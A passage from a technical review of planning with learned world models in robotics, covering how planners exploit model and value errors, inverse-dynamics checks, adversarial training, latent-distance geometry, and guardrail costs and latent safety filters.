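In TD-MPC2, which searches only three steps ahead, the planner can exploit errors in the value function as well as in the world model. *TD-M(PC)²* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared the value function's estimates with the returns the agent's policy obtained over 100 episodes. The estimates were 15 percent too high for a one-legged robot learning to stand, 231 percent too high for a trotting dog, and 2,159 percent too high for a running humanoid with 61 action dimensions.

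A uniform overestimate would be harmless, but errors this large are unlikely to be equal everywhere. Planning three steps ahead does little to reduce their influence. According to Lin and colleagues' analysis, looking $H$ steps ahead multiplies the effect of value errors by at most $\gamma^{H-1}$, where $\gamma$ is the discount. With $H=3$ and $\gamma=0.99$, this factor is 0.98, a guaranteed reduction of only 2 percent.

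They trace the overestimation to a mismatch between the planner and the policy. The planner chooses the agent's actions and so determines the training data, but the value function estimates the return from following the policy. If the policy favours an overrated action and the planner avoids it, the agent never observes the action's poor result. The overestimate persists, and training spreads it to the values of earlier states. An agent that followed its policy directly would try the action and correct the estimate.

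Their remedy keeps the policy close to the behaviour in the data:

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb E_{a\sim\pi}[Q(s,a)]\quad\text{subject to}\quad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{data}})\le\epsilon.$$

Here $Q$ is the value function, $\pi_{\text{data}}$ is the planners that collected the data, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the policy departs from them. The value function then mostly evaluates actions that the agent has tried. The change takes fewer than ten lines of code, and the paper reports large improvements over TD-MPC2, especially on the 61-dimensional humanoids.

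The constraint applies to the policy and leaves the planner unconstrained. Earlier work constrained the planner itself, which Lin and colleagues argue reduces exploration. Dream-MPC, by contrast, applies a small penalty during planning for disagreement between value networks.

### Checking the actions against the prediction

A plan includes the actions that are supposed to produce the predicted states, so the two can be checked against each other. An inverse-dynamics model is a network that infers an action from the states before and after it. If it infers a different action from the planned one, the world model's prediction is inconsistent with the plan.

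In *ACID*, Seo, Kim and Kwak (2026) add this mismatch to the planning cost. They report that this improves planning with four world models on six tasks, and that it matches the ordinary planner's accuracy with substantially less computation.

Tian and colleagues found that this check has the wrong target for models such as DINO-WM and LeWM, which predict one state for every block of five actions. Suppose each action pushes an object along a line. The blocks $(1,1,1,1,1)$ and $(5,0,0,0,0)$ both move it by 5, so the states before and after a block determine only the sum of its actions, not the individual actions.

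A network trained to infer the single actions can do no better than predict their average, which is 1 for each if all orders are equally common. For the second block, the squared mismatch is $4^2+4\times1^2=20$, although nothing is wrong with the plan. In general, the mismatch splits into two parts:

$$\|\tilde g-a\|^2=\frac{1}{5}\,\|S(\tilde g)-S(a)\|^2+\|\tilde g^\perp-a^\perp\|^2.$$

Here $\tilde g$ is the inferred block, $a$ is the planned block, $S$ adds up the actions in a block, and $\perp$ marks what remains after subtracting the block's average from each action. The second part penalises good plans. On TwoRoom, a network predicted the sum with an $R^2$ of 0.96 (1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always predicting the average). Its $R^2$ for single actions was −0.04, and a network more than twenty times larger barely improved on that.

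#### The round-trip check

The round-trip check therefore compares only the sums. For a plan of $H$ blocks, it computes

$$r(a)=\frac1H\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\|g(\hat z_t,\hat z_{t+1})-S(a_t)\|^2$$

and minimises

$$\tilde c(a)=\hat c(a)+\beta\,\frac{\mathrm{sd}(\hat c)}{\mathrm{sd}(r)}\,r(a).$$

The two standard deviations, computed over the candidates in the current round, put cost and mismatch on the same scale, as in ACID. Training the network $g$ takes 4.5 minutes for Wall and 15 minutes for Cube, and the check adds 0.2 percent to planning time for Wall and 3.1 percent for Cube.

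With the check, success rose from 0.39 to 0.76 on Wall and from 0.64 to 0.79 on Cube. After 20 rounds on Wall, 80 percent of a predicted advantage was still real, compared with 44 percent without the check. The check probably works on Wall because the inverse model $g$ learns from images in which the agent moves two units per unit of action. If the world model predicts a move of 4 for actions that add up to 4, $g$ should infer a sum of about 2, which exposes the error. The two models were trained on the same data but didn't share this error, though they might share others.

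Checking single actions also raised success on Wall without replanning, to 0.64, but with replanning it lowered success from 0.88 to 0.76. This check used Tian and colleagues' own version of ACID's target, with their network and the weights ACID reports, so it doesn't reproduce the original system. With replanning, the round-trip check raised success on Cube from 0.70 to 0.81 but made almost no difference on Wall, where planning a second time already fixed most failures.

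The check helped MPPI with JEPA-WM on Wall the most, raising success from 0.56 to 0.94. On Reacher, where CEM lost almost half of the problems it had solved, the check raised success only from 0.37 to 0.41. Reacher's actions are torques, whose effect depends on when they act as well as on their sum.

An inverse model also becomes less reliable over longer gaps between states. *Dynamics-Informed Action Learning for Goal-Conditioned Latent Planning* (2026) reports an $R^2$ of −4.55 on Cube and −16.8 on PushT when the two states are ten steps apart, far worse than predicting the average. The paper uses the inferred actions only as a first guess for CEM, and they still raised average success from 61.5 to 73.0 percent. Actions this inaccurate can help start a search, but a penalty based on them would reject good plans.

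### The cost of a stronger penalty

Every penalty in this section can also reject a good plan because it is unusual. Suppose a planner has three candidates:

| Plan | Predicted cost | True cost | Penalty $\mu$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| New and good | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| False | 1 | 9 | 2 |

The planner chooses the false plan when the weight is below 1, the good new plan when it is between 1 and 3, and the familiar plan when it is above 3. If the good plan also had a penalty of 2, the planner would not choose it at any weight. A penalty is therefore useful only if it is usually larger for false plans than for good new ones, whatever the weight.

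The round-trip check sometimes lowered success for planners that rarely exploited their model. Tian and colleagues tested seven such settings and found no significant gain in the six that used the released models unchanged. Success fell from 0.67 to 0.52 for CEM with JEPA-WM on PushT, and from 1.00 to 0.92 for CEM with DINO-WM on PointMaze, though the second drop is only four problems out of 50. In the seventh setting, TwoRoom with recalculated internal statistics, the check raised success from 0.76 to 0.85. Across all fourteen settings, the gain grew with the adversarial rate (rank correlation 0.85). It therefore makes sense to measure that rate by executing some plans before adding the check.

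If the agent is still learning, caution also limits the data it collects. When Boney and colleagues trained new agents with the denoising penalty, the simulated cheetah learned to run within a few episodes. But it stopped improving after about ten episodes, and PETS without the penalty eventually did better. Adding random noise to the actions raised the final performance considerably, which suggests that the penalty had kept the agent from trying new movements.

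A planner can stay close to the data and still produce new plans. Janner and colleagues trained Diffuser only on straight paths, and it joined parts of them into V-shaped routes. Each short stretch was familiar even though the whole route was new. Penalising unfamiliar single steps or short windows still allows this kind of recombination, but penalising unfamiliar complete plans would not.

### Can the search exploit the penalty too?

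The planner minimises the penalised cost, so it also selects plans for which the penalty is too low. These plans are rarer, because both the model and the penalty must be wrong about them. In the earlier example, the model badly underestimates the cost of one candidate in 1,000. If the penalty misses a tenth of these, one candidate in 10,000 still has a penalised cost that is far too low. The chance that a batch of 300 contains at least one falls from 26 percent to 3 percent, but the chance is still 59 percent for 9,000 draws and 83 percent for 18,000.

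In their experiments, Boney and colleagues used the squared denoising error as a penalty, which can be zero away from the data even when the denoiser is perfect. Suppose all data lie at −1 and 1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5. The best denoiser is then $g(x)=\tanh(4x)$, which leaves $x=0$ unchanged, so the penalty there is zero. Gradient descent on the penalty leads to this point from anywhere within 0.33 of it. Following the learned gradient of the density itself, as Suh and colleagues do, leads away from it. Boney and colleagues argue that planning won't exploit their denoiser's errors, because the denoiser represents the gradient of the data's log density directly. In the reactor experiment, 10,000 rounds of Adam produced no visible exploitation of the penalty, so the problem may seldom matter in practice.

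The round-trip check seems to weaken under a longer search. When Tian and colleagues doubled the number of rounds to 60, success with the check fell from 0.76 to 0.65 on Wall, still well above the 0.28 for CEM alone. Success hardly changed on Cube and TwoRoom, and tripling the number of candidates didn't lower it on Wall.

These tests used CEM and MPPI, which use only the value of the penalty. A gradient planner could also use the penalty's derivative, computed through the inverse model, and might find plans that pass the check when they shouldn't in fewer steps. In image recognition, attackers have defeated many detectors of adversarial examples by including the detector in the function they optimise.

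## Can a world model be trained so that plans made with it hold up?

Penalties and checks during planning don't remove the model's errors. Better training might, but ordinary training minimises the average prediction error on recorded data, whereas the agent needs plans that work. *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Lambert, Amos and colleagues, 2020) named this problem objective mismatch.

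One study trained 1,000 models of a cart balancing a pole and 2,400 of a running cheetah, and used CEM to plan with them. It measured each model's accuracy by likelihood, the probability the model gave to the next states in a test set. More accurate models tended to earn more reward when the test data came from expert runs, but there was no clear trend when the data was spread over the whole state space.

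They then took a cart-pole model that earned a reward of 176 and altered only its last layer, about 1 percent of its parameters. They used an evolutionary search to find changes that lowered the reward without lowering the likelihood. The reward fell to 98 while the likelihood rose slightly. Models with the same validation loss can therefore differ greatly in how well they control the cart.

As a partial remedy, Lambert and colleagues gave more weight to training examples near the best trajectory. This helped when data were scarce, but it requires already knowing the trajectory the planner is supposed to find. Keeping only examples very close to that trajectory made control worse, because the model then learned too little about small deviations from it. Wei, Lambert and colleagues (2023) survey and classify several families of later remedies in *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch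 in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*.

The cart-pole planner maximised a known reward, but planners for DINO-WM and LeWM minimise a distance between latent states. That distance can be small for a plan that fails, even when the model predicts the final state correctly. Poor dynamics cause a separate problem, because the model predicts the wrong final state and the predicted cost then differs from the true cost. Better data and adversarial training reduce these prediction errors, while a better latent distance makes a low cost a more reliable sign that the plan will succeed.

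### Collecting data where the planner goes

If a planner exploits an error in the model, executing its plan produces an example of that error. In the earlier example, where the system moves twice as far as predicted, training on the result of the planner's push corrects the model's prediction for the action the planner had overrated.

Agents that learn while acting, such as PETS, collect data in this way as a matter of course. Agrawal and colleagues apply the idea to a DINO-WM model already trained on recorded data, and call it Online World Modeling:

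1. Take the start and end of a recorded trajectory as a new planning problem.
2. Find a plan by gradient descent through the model.
3. Execute the plan in the simulator.
4. Encode the resulting images and add the trajectory to the training data.
5. Fine-tune the model and repeat.

The procedure adapts DAgger (dataset aggregation), a method for training policies. In DAgger, a policy acts, an expert says what to do in the states it reaches, and the policy is retrained on the expert's answers. Here the simulator replaces the expert.

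Without a simulator, a robot has to carry out the plans. Agrawal and colleagues used 6,000 executed plans for PushT. If each took one minute, including resetting the scene, a robot would need 100 hours, and some of the plans would be bad.

The extra data improved gradient planning on PointMaze but not on PushT or Wall.

### Training against the worst nearby input

Adversarial World Modeling, the other method from Agrawal and colleagues, needs no new trials. It shifts each recorded latent state and action slightly, in whatever way makes the prediction worst, and trains the model to predict the recorded outcome anyway:

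$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb E\left[\max_{\|\delta_z\|_\infty\le\epsilon_z,\;\|\delta_a\|_\infty\le\epsilon_a}\|f_\theta(z_t+\delta_z,\;a_t+\delta_a)-z_{t+1}\|^2\right].$$

Here $a_t$ is the action taken from the latent state $z_t$. The limits $\epsilon_z$ and $\epsilon_a$ apply to each entry separately, and the method sets them in proportion to the spread of the data. Finding the exact maximum would be slow, so the method approximates it in one step. It starts from a random shift within the limits and computes the derivative of the error with respect to each entry. It then moves each entry by $1.25\epsilon$ in the direction that increases the error and clips any entry that exceeds its limit. This takes two backward passes per update instead of one. Versions with two or three steps were slower and did not consistently give better plans.

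The earlier rippled network, which predicts $u+0.01\sin(1000u)$ when the real outcome is $u$, shows why this can smooth a model. The ripple adds only 0.00005 to the ordinary squared error. If the loss is instead computed at the worst shift of the push, up to 0.02, the ripple adds about 0.0004, so removing it lowers this loss about eight times as much as it lowers the ordinary one.

The method introduces some error because it keeps the training target the same when a push changes slightly, although the real outcome would also change slightly. With large shifts, the model learns to treat inputs as the same even when their differences matter. In tests on Wall, large shifts of the latent state lowered success considerably.

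RAMBO, which Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes introduced in 2022 for learning a policy from recorded data, uses a different kind of adversarial training. It alters the model's predictions to reduce the reward that the current policy earns in the model, while a second loss term keeps the model close to the recorded transitions. The model therefore becomes pessimistic mainly where data are sparse, and the policy learns to avoid those regions. Agrawal and colleagues' shifts, which don't depend on the goal or the cost, make the model less erratic but not pessimistic, so an unfamiliar plan can still look better than it is.

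*Mismatched No More* (Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2021) goes further and trains the model and policy on a single objective, a lower bound on the expected reward. A classifier learns to tell real transitions from predicted ones. The model learns to produce transitions that the classifier mistakes for real ones, and the policy learns to avoid states where the classifier can tell the difference. This addresses objective mismatch directly, but the resulting model is specific to one task, whereas DINO-WM's has to work for any goal image.

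#### Results against CEM

The table gives Agrawal and colleagues' results with replanning. The first four rows are success rates in percent. In Rope and Granular, a robot arm arranges a rope or a pile of particles, and the score measures how closely the result matches the goal, with 100 as a perfect match.

| Task | Gradient descent, original model | Gradient descent, online data | Gradient descent, adversarial training | CEM, original model |
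|---|---|---|---|---|
| PushT | 76 | 76 | 92 | 92 |
| PointMaze | 68 | 88 | 98 | 92 |
| Wall | 80 | 80 | 96 | 82 |
| Reacher | 42 | – | 76 | 66 |
| Rope | 18 | – | 39 | 39 |
| Granular | 74 | – | 79 | 80 |

Adversarial training clearly helps planning by gradient descent. Agrawal and colleagues also report that gradient planning takes about a tenth as long as CEM. On PushT, computing one plan took from seconds to a couple of minutes with gradient descent, depending on the number of steps, and from a few minutes to over half an hour with CEM.

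The lead over CEM in success rate is less certain. It amounts to three of 50 problems on PointMaze and five of 50 on Reacher. In a separate comparison, the same adversarial method reached 94 percent on both PointMaze and Wall, which gives some idea of how much the results vary. CEM also planned with the original model, so if adversarial training helps CEM too, part of the lead comes from the model rather than from gradient descent.

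Gradient descent has a clearer advantage in a test with recorded human movement, at least for long plans. Each action consists of 48 numbers that describe a change in whole-body pose. At the longest horizon, CEM did worse than gradient descent even when both used the original model. But CEM had only 128 candidates per round, which is very few for 48 dimensions.

The method also seems to work with LeWM, where it raised gradient planning's score from 72 to 82 percent on PushT and from 74 to 80 percent on Wall.

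### Does smoothness matter more than coverage?

Agrawal and colleagues conclude that gaps in the training data may not be why gradient planning fails, and that more data and computation alone won't make it viable. They argue that the predicted cost must vary more smoothly with the actions, because only adversarial training smoothed it and narrowed the gap between the model and the simulator.

The experiments can't establish this because the two methods received different amounts of training. On PushT, adversarial training used all 20,000 trajectories, while the online method fine-tuned on 6,000 new ones. On PointMaze, adversarial training used all 2,000 and the online method used 500 new ones. Both used 1,920 on Wall, but the adversarial method went through them twice and the online method once. The online method still gained 20 points on PointMaze with a quarter as many trajectories, so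 coverage seems to matter there.

The online method also executes only finished plans, so the model gets no data about the many other action sequences that gradient descent tries along the way. Adversarial training improves coverage as well as smoothness, because every shifted input is a point outside the recorded data.

On Wall, Agrawal and colleagues varied the size of the shifts, including zero, and found no consistent effect until the shifts of the latent state became large. With both shifts at zero, the method is ordinary fine-tuning on the old data. If that setting did as well as the others, the gain from 80 to 96 percent came from the additional training, not the shifts. Wall is also a poor test of dynamics, because replanning hides most of the harm from its mislabelled positions, and both methods were tested only with replanning.

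The results do support the narrower conclusion that training on a few thousand executed plans can fail to improve a gradient planner, and that adversarial training is an alternative that needs few resources and no simulator.

### Accurate predictions do not fix the cost

Even a perfect predictor can have a useless latent distance. Suppose an agent at (0, 0) on a plane has actions that add to its position. It is closer to a goal at (1, 0) than to one at (0, 2). If the encoder multiplies the first coordinate by 3 and the predictor does the same to the first part of each action, all predictions remain exact, but the first goal is now at (3, 0) in latent space and the second is closer. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) proves more generally that if the directions from a state to two goals are linearly independent, some equally exact model reverses which goal is closer.

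LeWM shows what this freedom can lead to in practice. In *LeWorldModel* (2026), Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues train the encoder and predictor together with a loss of two terms:

$$\|\hat z_{t+1}-z_{t+1}\|^2+0.1\,\mathrm{SIGReg}(Z).$$

With the first term alone, the encoder could map every image to the same vector, which would make prediction trivial. This failure is called collapse. SIGReg prevents it by projecting a batch of latent states $Z$ onto 1,024 random directions and penalising departures from a standard normal distribution along each. The model has 15 million parameters and represents an image with 192 numbers, so it plans up to 48 times as fast as DINO-WM.

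Neither term involves the distance to the goal, which the planner will minimise. Maes and colleagues found that LeWM did better than DINO-WM on PushT and Reacher but worse on TwoRoom, the simplest task. They suggest that TwoRoom's state has too few real dimensions to spread easily over a 192-dimensional Gaussian.

*Representation Geometry Matters for Planning with JEPA World Models* (Hu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compares latent distances with distances in the physical quantities that matter for each task, such as a block's position and angle. The table gives the rank correlation between the two over pairs of images.

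| Task | LeWM | DINO-WM |
|---|---|---|
| PushT | 0.13 | 0.70 |
| Reacher | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| Cube | 0.00 | 0.46 |
| TwoRoom | 0.41 | 0.85 |
| PointMaze | 0.52 | 0.50 |

LeWM's latent states contain most of these quantities, since a small network can decode them accurately, but a quantity can be present in the latent states and still hardly affect the distance between them. Suppose one latent entry encodes the robot arm with a variance of 1, and another the cube with a variance of 0.01. A decoder can multiply the second entry by ten and recover the cube's position exactly, yet the cube accounts for only about 1 percent of the average squared distance.

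However, these correlations don't predict planning success very well. LeWM beat DINO-WM on PushT despite having a much lower correlation, and in tests by Tian and colleagues, LeWM solved over 60 percent of Cube problems with a correlation of zero. A planner compares outcomes reachable from one starting state, and a distance can rank those correctly even if it is meaningless for random pairs of images. *Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold* (2026) reports this pattern in LeWM, whose distance follows physical distance between nearby states but stops rising for states further apart.

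#### Matching latent distances to physical ones

Hu and colleagues' method, SCALE, adds a third term to LeWM's loss to encourage a stronger correlation between latent and physical distances. With iCEM as the planner, SCALE raised average success by 10.2 points on TwoRoom, 6.5 on Cube, 4.4 on PushT and about 2.5 on each of the other two tasks. A control version, which used the same physical data only to make physical quantities easier to read out, gave less consistent gains. This supports the view that the problem was the latent distance itself.

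Training SCALE requires the true positions and angles, which are available from a simulator but not from a camera. Someone also has to decide which quantities matter. Physical distance can also mislead, because two points on opposite sides of a wall are close together even if the route between them is long.

Hu and colleagues also prove a bound on how much worse the chosen candidate can be than the best one. It is the sum of a term for imperfect correlation and a term for rollout error, so it separates a poor cost from poor dynamics. The first term is

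$$2s_q\sqrt{M(1-\rho)},$$

where $M$ is the number of candidates, $\rho$ is the correlation between the two squared distances to the goal and $s_q$ is the spread of the physical one. With 300 candidates, this term falls below $s_q$ only if $\rho$ exceeds 0.999. The bound therefore explains how the two problems add up but is too loose to predict success.

### Straightening the path to the goal

A distance can also follow progress without physical labels. Wang, Bounou and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Straightening for Latent Planning*, start from the observation that recorded trajectories curve strongly in DINOv2's feature space. On a curved path, moving towards the goal can increase the straight-line distance to it. Their training loss therefore includes

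$$1-\frac{v_t\cdot v_{t+1}}{\|v_t\|\,\|v_{t+1}\|},\qquad v_t=z_{t+1}-z_t,$$

which is zero when two successive movements in latent space point the same way.

Straightening should also help gradient descent. For a linear model $z_{t+1}=Az_t+Ba_t$, let $\varepsilon$ be the size of $A-I$, which is zero if the state stays put when the agent does nothing. If $B$ treats all directions equally, the condition number of the planning problem is at most

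$$\left(\frac{1+\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}\right)^{2(H-1)}.$$

For five model steps, this is 5 when $\varepsilon=0.1$ and 141 when $\varepsilon=0.3$. For 25 steps and $\varepsilon=0.1$, it is about 15,000, so the guarantee is useful only for short or very straight rollouts.

Wang and colleagues tested this with a projector, a small trained network that reduces each DINOv2 patch from 384 numbers to 8. The table gives the success rates, in percent, of open-loop plans found by gradient descent.

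| Latent space | Wall | U-shaped maze | Medium maze | PushT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 features | 53 | 35 | 41 | 56 |
| With projector | 80 | 44 | 72 | 70 |
| With projector and straightening | 91 | 94 | 83 | 77 |

The projector accounts for most of the improvement on Wall, the medium maze and PushT, and straightening accounts for nearly all of it only in the U-shaped maze. Wang and colleagues suggest that learning to predict already straightens the space somewhat, but a projector also discards detail that the planner doesn't need. *Latent Projection for Latent Planning* (2026) likewise finds that plans are better when distance is measured in a suitable subspace of the latent state rather than over the whole state.

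Straightening the representation space can't correct errors in the model's rollouts. On PushT, with goals 50 steps away, replanning succeeded in 27 percent of trials with DINOv2 features and 24 percent with the straightened projector. In failed trials, the predicted movement drifted away from the real movement. In the medium maze, where the dynamics are simpler, straightening raised success from 65 to 88 percent.

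Straight trajectories don't guarantee a good cost. *Toward Physically Grounded JEPA World Models for Goal-Conditioned Robotic Planning* (2026) found that LeWM had the straightest trajectories of the models it compared on Cube but a lower success rate. LeWM's movements there varied in far fewer directions, so a path can be straight because the model leaves out much of what changes.

### Learning the distance from experience

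Straight-line distance is the same in both directions, but in many tasks it is harder to go from one state to another than to go back. A robot can push a block off a table in one step and may never get it back. Learned costs can represent this difference. *Time-to-Goal* (2026) leaves the encoder and predictor unchanged and replaces the latent distance with a learned measure of progress, so any improvement comes from the cost. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* trains a critic to estimate the cost of reaching a given goal. *Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models* (2026) instead trains the latent space so that its ordinary distance matches such an estimate.

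*Progress-JEPA* (2026) uses both approaches. On TwoRoom and Reacher, its planner minimises a learned estimate of the time between two states. On PushT and Cube, the estimate only shapes the latent space during training, and the planner minimises the ordinary distance. Its success rate was 14.2 points higher than LeWM's on Cube and no lower on any other task.

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) found the opposite ranking in *D-JEPA*, where both models chose from the same fixed lists of action sequences. The time-based model, which they call TD-JEPA, succeeded in 77 percent of PushT trials, compared with 84 percent for LeWM. On Reacher, TD-JEPA succeeded in 69 percent and LeWM in 87 percent. For PushT, Liu and colleagues picked starting states where the choice between good and bad sequences was close, so a measure of progress that helps a search over a wide range may be less useful for fine distinctions.

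#### Training on the outcomes of competing plans

Liu and colleagues see these close choices as the main weakness of current models. For each of 96 PushT problems, they compared LeWM's predicted costs with the true costs after execution. The rank correlation was 0.90 over all candidates but only 0.11 among the four with the lowest predicted cost. Some of this drop is unavoidable, because the best four differ less from one another. If costs and errors were normally distributed and the model were equally accurate everywhere, taking the best four of 63 would lower the correlation to between 0.4 and 0.5. The remaining drop suggests that the model is less accurate for the plans it ranks best. Both costs use the same latent distance, so the errors come from the model's dynamics.

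D-JEPA learns from such cases directly. During training, a simulator executes all the candidates from the same starting state and records which ones succeed. A network then uses the predictions of both LeWM and TD-JEPA to evaluate the candidates together and adjust each one's score by a limited amount. Because the network is trained on actual outcomes, it can compensate for both a poor cost function and poor dynamics.

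With D-JEPA, success was 88 percent on PushT and 94 percent on Reacher. In 100 trials on a real robot arm, where V-JEPA 2-AC supplied the candidates, success rose from 64 to 81 percent. Much of the benefit seems to come from combining two models. In a separate PushT test, the network reached 84 percent with either model's predictions alone and 94 percent with both. The released JEPA-WM reached 98 percent on the same problems without any correction, so a better base model can matter more than learning to re-rank a weaker model's candidates.

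In the simulated control tests, D-JEPA chose from fixed lists of action sequences, with 63 per problem in the PushT setup. A typical CEM search samples 9,000 sequences and shifts its sampling towards those that score best. The learned correction also makes errors, and a fixed list gives the planner little opportunity to pick sequences that score well because of them.

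## Do safety terms in the cost hold when the model is wrong?

If an agent chooses its actions by minimising a cost, designers can put safety rules into that cost. LeCun has argued for this since 2022 and calls such terms guardrails. In slides for a talk, LeCun (2023) adds guardrail costs for every state in the predicted trajectory and notes that the result is identical to MPC. With guardrail terms $G_k$ and weights $w_k$, the agent solves

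$$\min_{a_1,\dots,a_H}\;C_{\text{task}}(\hat z_H)+\sum_{t=1}^{H}\sum_k w_k\,G_k(\hat z_t).$$

The proposal has advantages over training a policy to behave well. A guardrail applies to every plan, including plans for goals that nobody anticipated, whereas a policy's good behaviour depends on whether its training covered the situation. Engineers can read the term, test it on recorded states and change its weight without retraining the model. LeCun (2024) aims for systems that are controllable and safe "by design, not by fine-tuning". In Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason*, the hard-wired part of the cost is immutable, so learning can't weaken the behavioural constraints it contains. *Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence* adds that explicit planning would make an agent much easier to interpret, provided people can understand the model's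 hidden states. LeCun also says that acting without being able to predict the consequences "might be dangerous" (Brown University, *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI*, 2026).

The 2022 proposal does not specify the form of its guardrail terms. If a guardrail is a penalty that adds 5 to the cost, the planner will break the rule when doing so lowers the task cost by 6. A hard constraint, $G_k(\hat z_t)\le 0$ at every step, rules out this trade. But the penalty and the constraint are both computed from the predicted states $\hat z_t$, so a plan that satisfies every guardrail in the model can still violate one in the real world.

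### A margin against model error

Suppose a robot has to pass a pillar without touching it. The model predicts a clearance $\hat d$ and the real clearance is $d$. To allow for model error, the designer requires $\hat d\ge m$ instead of $\hat d>0$. If the model never overestimates the clearance by as much as $m$, every plan that passes this check avoids the pillar.

Choosing $m$ is the hard part. If the error in the predicted clearance is normal with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres and the margin is 30 centimetres, a plan that would just touch the pillar has a 0.13 percent chance of passing the check. But passing close to the pillar shortens the route, so the search may try many such plans. If it tries 300 with independent errors, the chance that at least one passes is 33 percent. If it tries 9,000, about 12 pass on average because the model overestimates their clearance, and the planner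 ranks them above the longer, safe routes.

Keeping the chance of a false pass below 5 percent for 9,000 such plans requires a margin of 44 centimetres. With that margin, a robot 50 centimetres wide could not go through a doorway 1.2 metres wide, which leaves 35 centimetres on each side. Even this margin does not protect against the kind of error that Lutter and colleagues found, where the model predicted that a ball would pass through a solid cup.

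A fixed margin is also too wide where the model is accurate and too narrow where it isn't. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun says that future systems should be able to predict how reliable their predictions are. A planner could use those reliability estimates to set the margin. LeCun raises the idea while discussing curiosity, where uncertainty about an action is a reason to try it and learn from the result, whereas for a guardrail it would be a reason to avoid the action.

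### Accurate predictions with the wrong guardrail

A guardrail can also fail because it leaves out a kind of harm. A term that keeps a robot's gripper away from people doesn't cover a trolley that the robot pushes into someone. The model may predict the injury correctly, and the planner may still choose the plan because no term penalises the injury. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey, recommends separating this failure from model error so that researchers don't blame an inaccurate model for a missing safety objective.

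Part of the debate about LeCun's proposal is about this specification problem, because nobody knows how to write a cost term for something as broad as concern for other people. *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, an essay responding to such a criticism, suggests changes to the architecture. It concedes that the result would not be provably safe, but says that other practical approaches, such as training on human feedback, are not provably safe either.

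The two problems can occur together when the guardrail is a learned network. The planner can then find states that the network wrongly rates as safe, even if the world model predicts those states correctly. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) formally relates the two problems. It calls a model exploitable if one policy scores higher than another in the model but lower in the real environment. The paper shows how to restate any such case as reward hacking, in which an agent scores well on a flawed reward, and proves that there is no general way to restate reward hacking as model exploitation.

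### Latent safety filters

Much of the experimental evidence comes from latent safety filters, which check a robot's next action and replace it if it looks dangerous. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, train a classifier $\ell(z)$ that is negative for failures, such as a spilled liquid or a fallen block. They then use the world model to learn a safety value:

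$$V(z)=\min\Big\{\ell(z),\;\max_a V\big(f_\theta(z,a)\big)\Big\}.$$

The value $V$ is the worst future value of $\ell$ if the robot does everything it can to stay safe. For example, a car that is moving too fast to stop before a wall has a negative $V$ although it hasn't hit anything yet. When the value predicted for the next state is too low, the filter substitutes an action from a fallback policy. A planner could use the same value as a guardrail term.

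In one simulated task, a robot had to lift a block from between two others without knocking them over. The controller had been trained with a penalty for knocking blocks over, but it still did so in 36 percent of 50 trials. The filter reduced this to 20 percent and raised success from 64 to 80 percent. A competing filter, which estimates the risk of failure, had a 22 percent failure rate at its stricter setting and left 70 percent of the tasks unfinished.

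On a simpler problem, in which a simulated car had to avoid an obstacle, the filter did almost as well as one that knew the car's exact position and dynamics. It kept the car safe from 240 of 250 starting positions where a collision was avoidable, compared with 246 for the other filter. Nakamura and colleagues then removed right turns from the training data. The filter became too cautious and classified states as unsafe if only a right turn could prevent a collision.

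Missing data can also make the filter overconfident. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) describes a car driving into a forbidden region that never appeared in training. The model predicted that the car would jump to a safe place, so the filter would have let it continue.

The UNISafe filter treats a predicted step as a failure if an ensemble of models disagrees about it by more than a threshold. Conformal prediction sets the threshold using recorded trajectories held out of training. With 99 such trajectories, for example, each gets a disagreement score, and the 95th smallest score becomes the threshold. A new trajectory from the same source then has at most a 5 percent chance of scoring above it.

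They tested the filters on a simulated robot that had to pull the middle block from a stack of three and leave the top one resting on the bottom one. The table gives percentages over 1,000 starting positions.

| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished | Steps with intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58 | 41 | 1 | 0 |
| Latent filter without uncertainty | 68 | 30 | 1 | 7 |
| UNISafe | 72 | 20 | 8 | 38 |
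| UNISafe with the variance of the ensemble's predictions | 54 | 18 | 28 | 51 |

UNISafe halved the failure rate, but one trial in five still failed. The last version was slightly safer but left more than a quarter of the tasks unfinished. On a real robot arm, Seo and colleagues replayed 50 action sequences that had toppled a Jenga tower, and UNISafe prevented more of the collapses than the filter that ignored uncertainty.

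UNISafe's statistical guarantee limits how often the filter flags familiar steps as unfamiliar, provided that new trajectories resemble the recorded ones. It doesn't limit how many unfamiliar steps the filter misses, and the model's prediction can be wrong even for a familiar step.

Latent filters also depend on what information the encoder keeps. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) points out that a filter must treat a safe and an unsafe situation alike if they have the same latent state. Of the three designs it compares, the one with a separate encoder for safety blocked the fewest safe actions and reached the most goals. An ordinary camera may not record the danger, so *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) tests models that also receive infrared or touch data. *AnySafe* (2025) lets the user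 change the safety rule while the robot is running by providing an image of what to avoid.

### When the ensemble agrees on a wrong prediction

*When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) tested UNISafe on an error that all the models in its ensemble share. The simulated car moved 1.5 times as fast in a slippery zone as it had in training. The ensemble's predictions still agreed inside the zone, and the car hit an obstacle.

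Their own filter uses errors that the robot can observe. After each step, it measures the distance between the predicted latent state and the encoding of the new image. It uses these errors to set a radius $q$, and judges the next action by the lowest safety value within that radius of the predicted state:

$$\bar V(\hat z_{t+1})=\min_{\|z-\hat z_{t+1}\|\le q}V(z).$$

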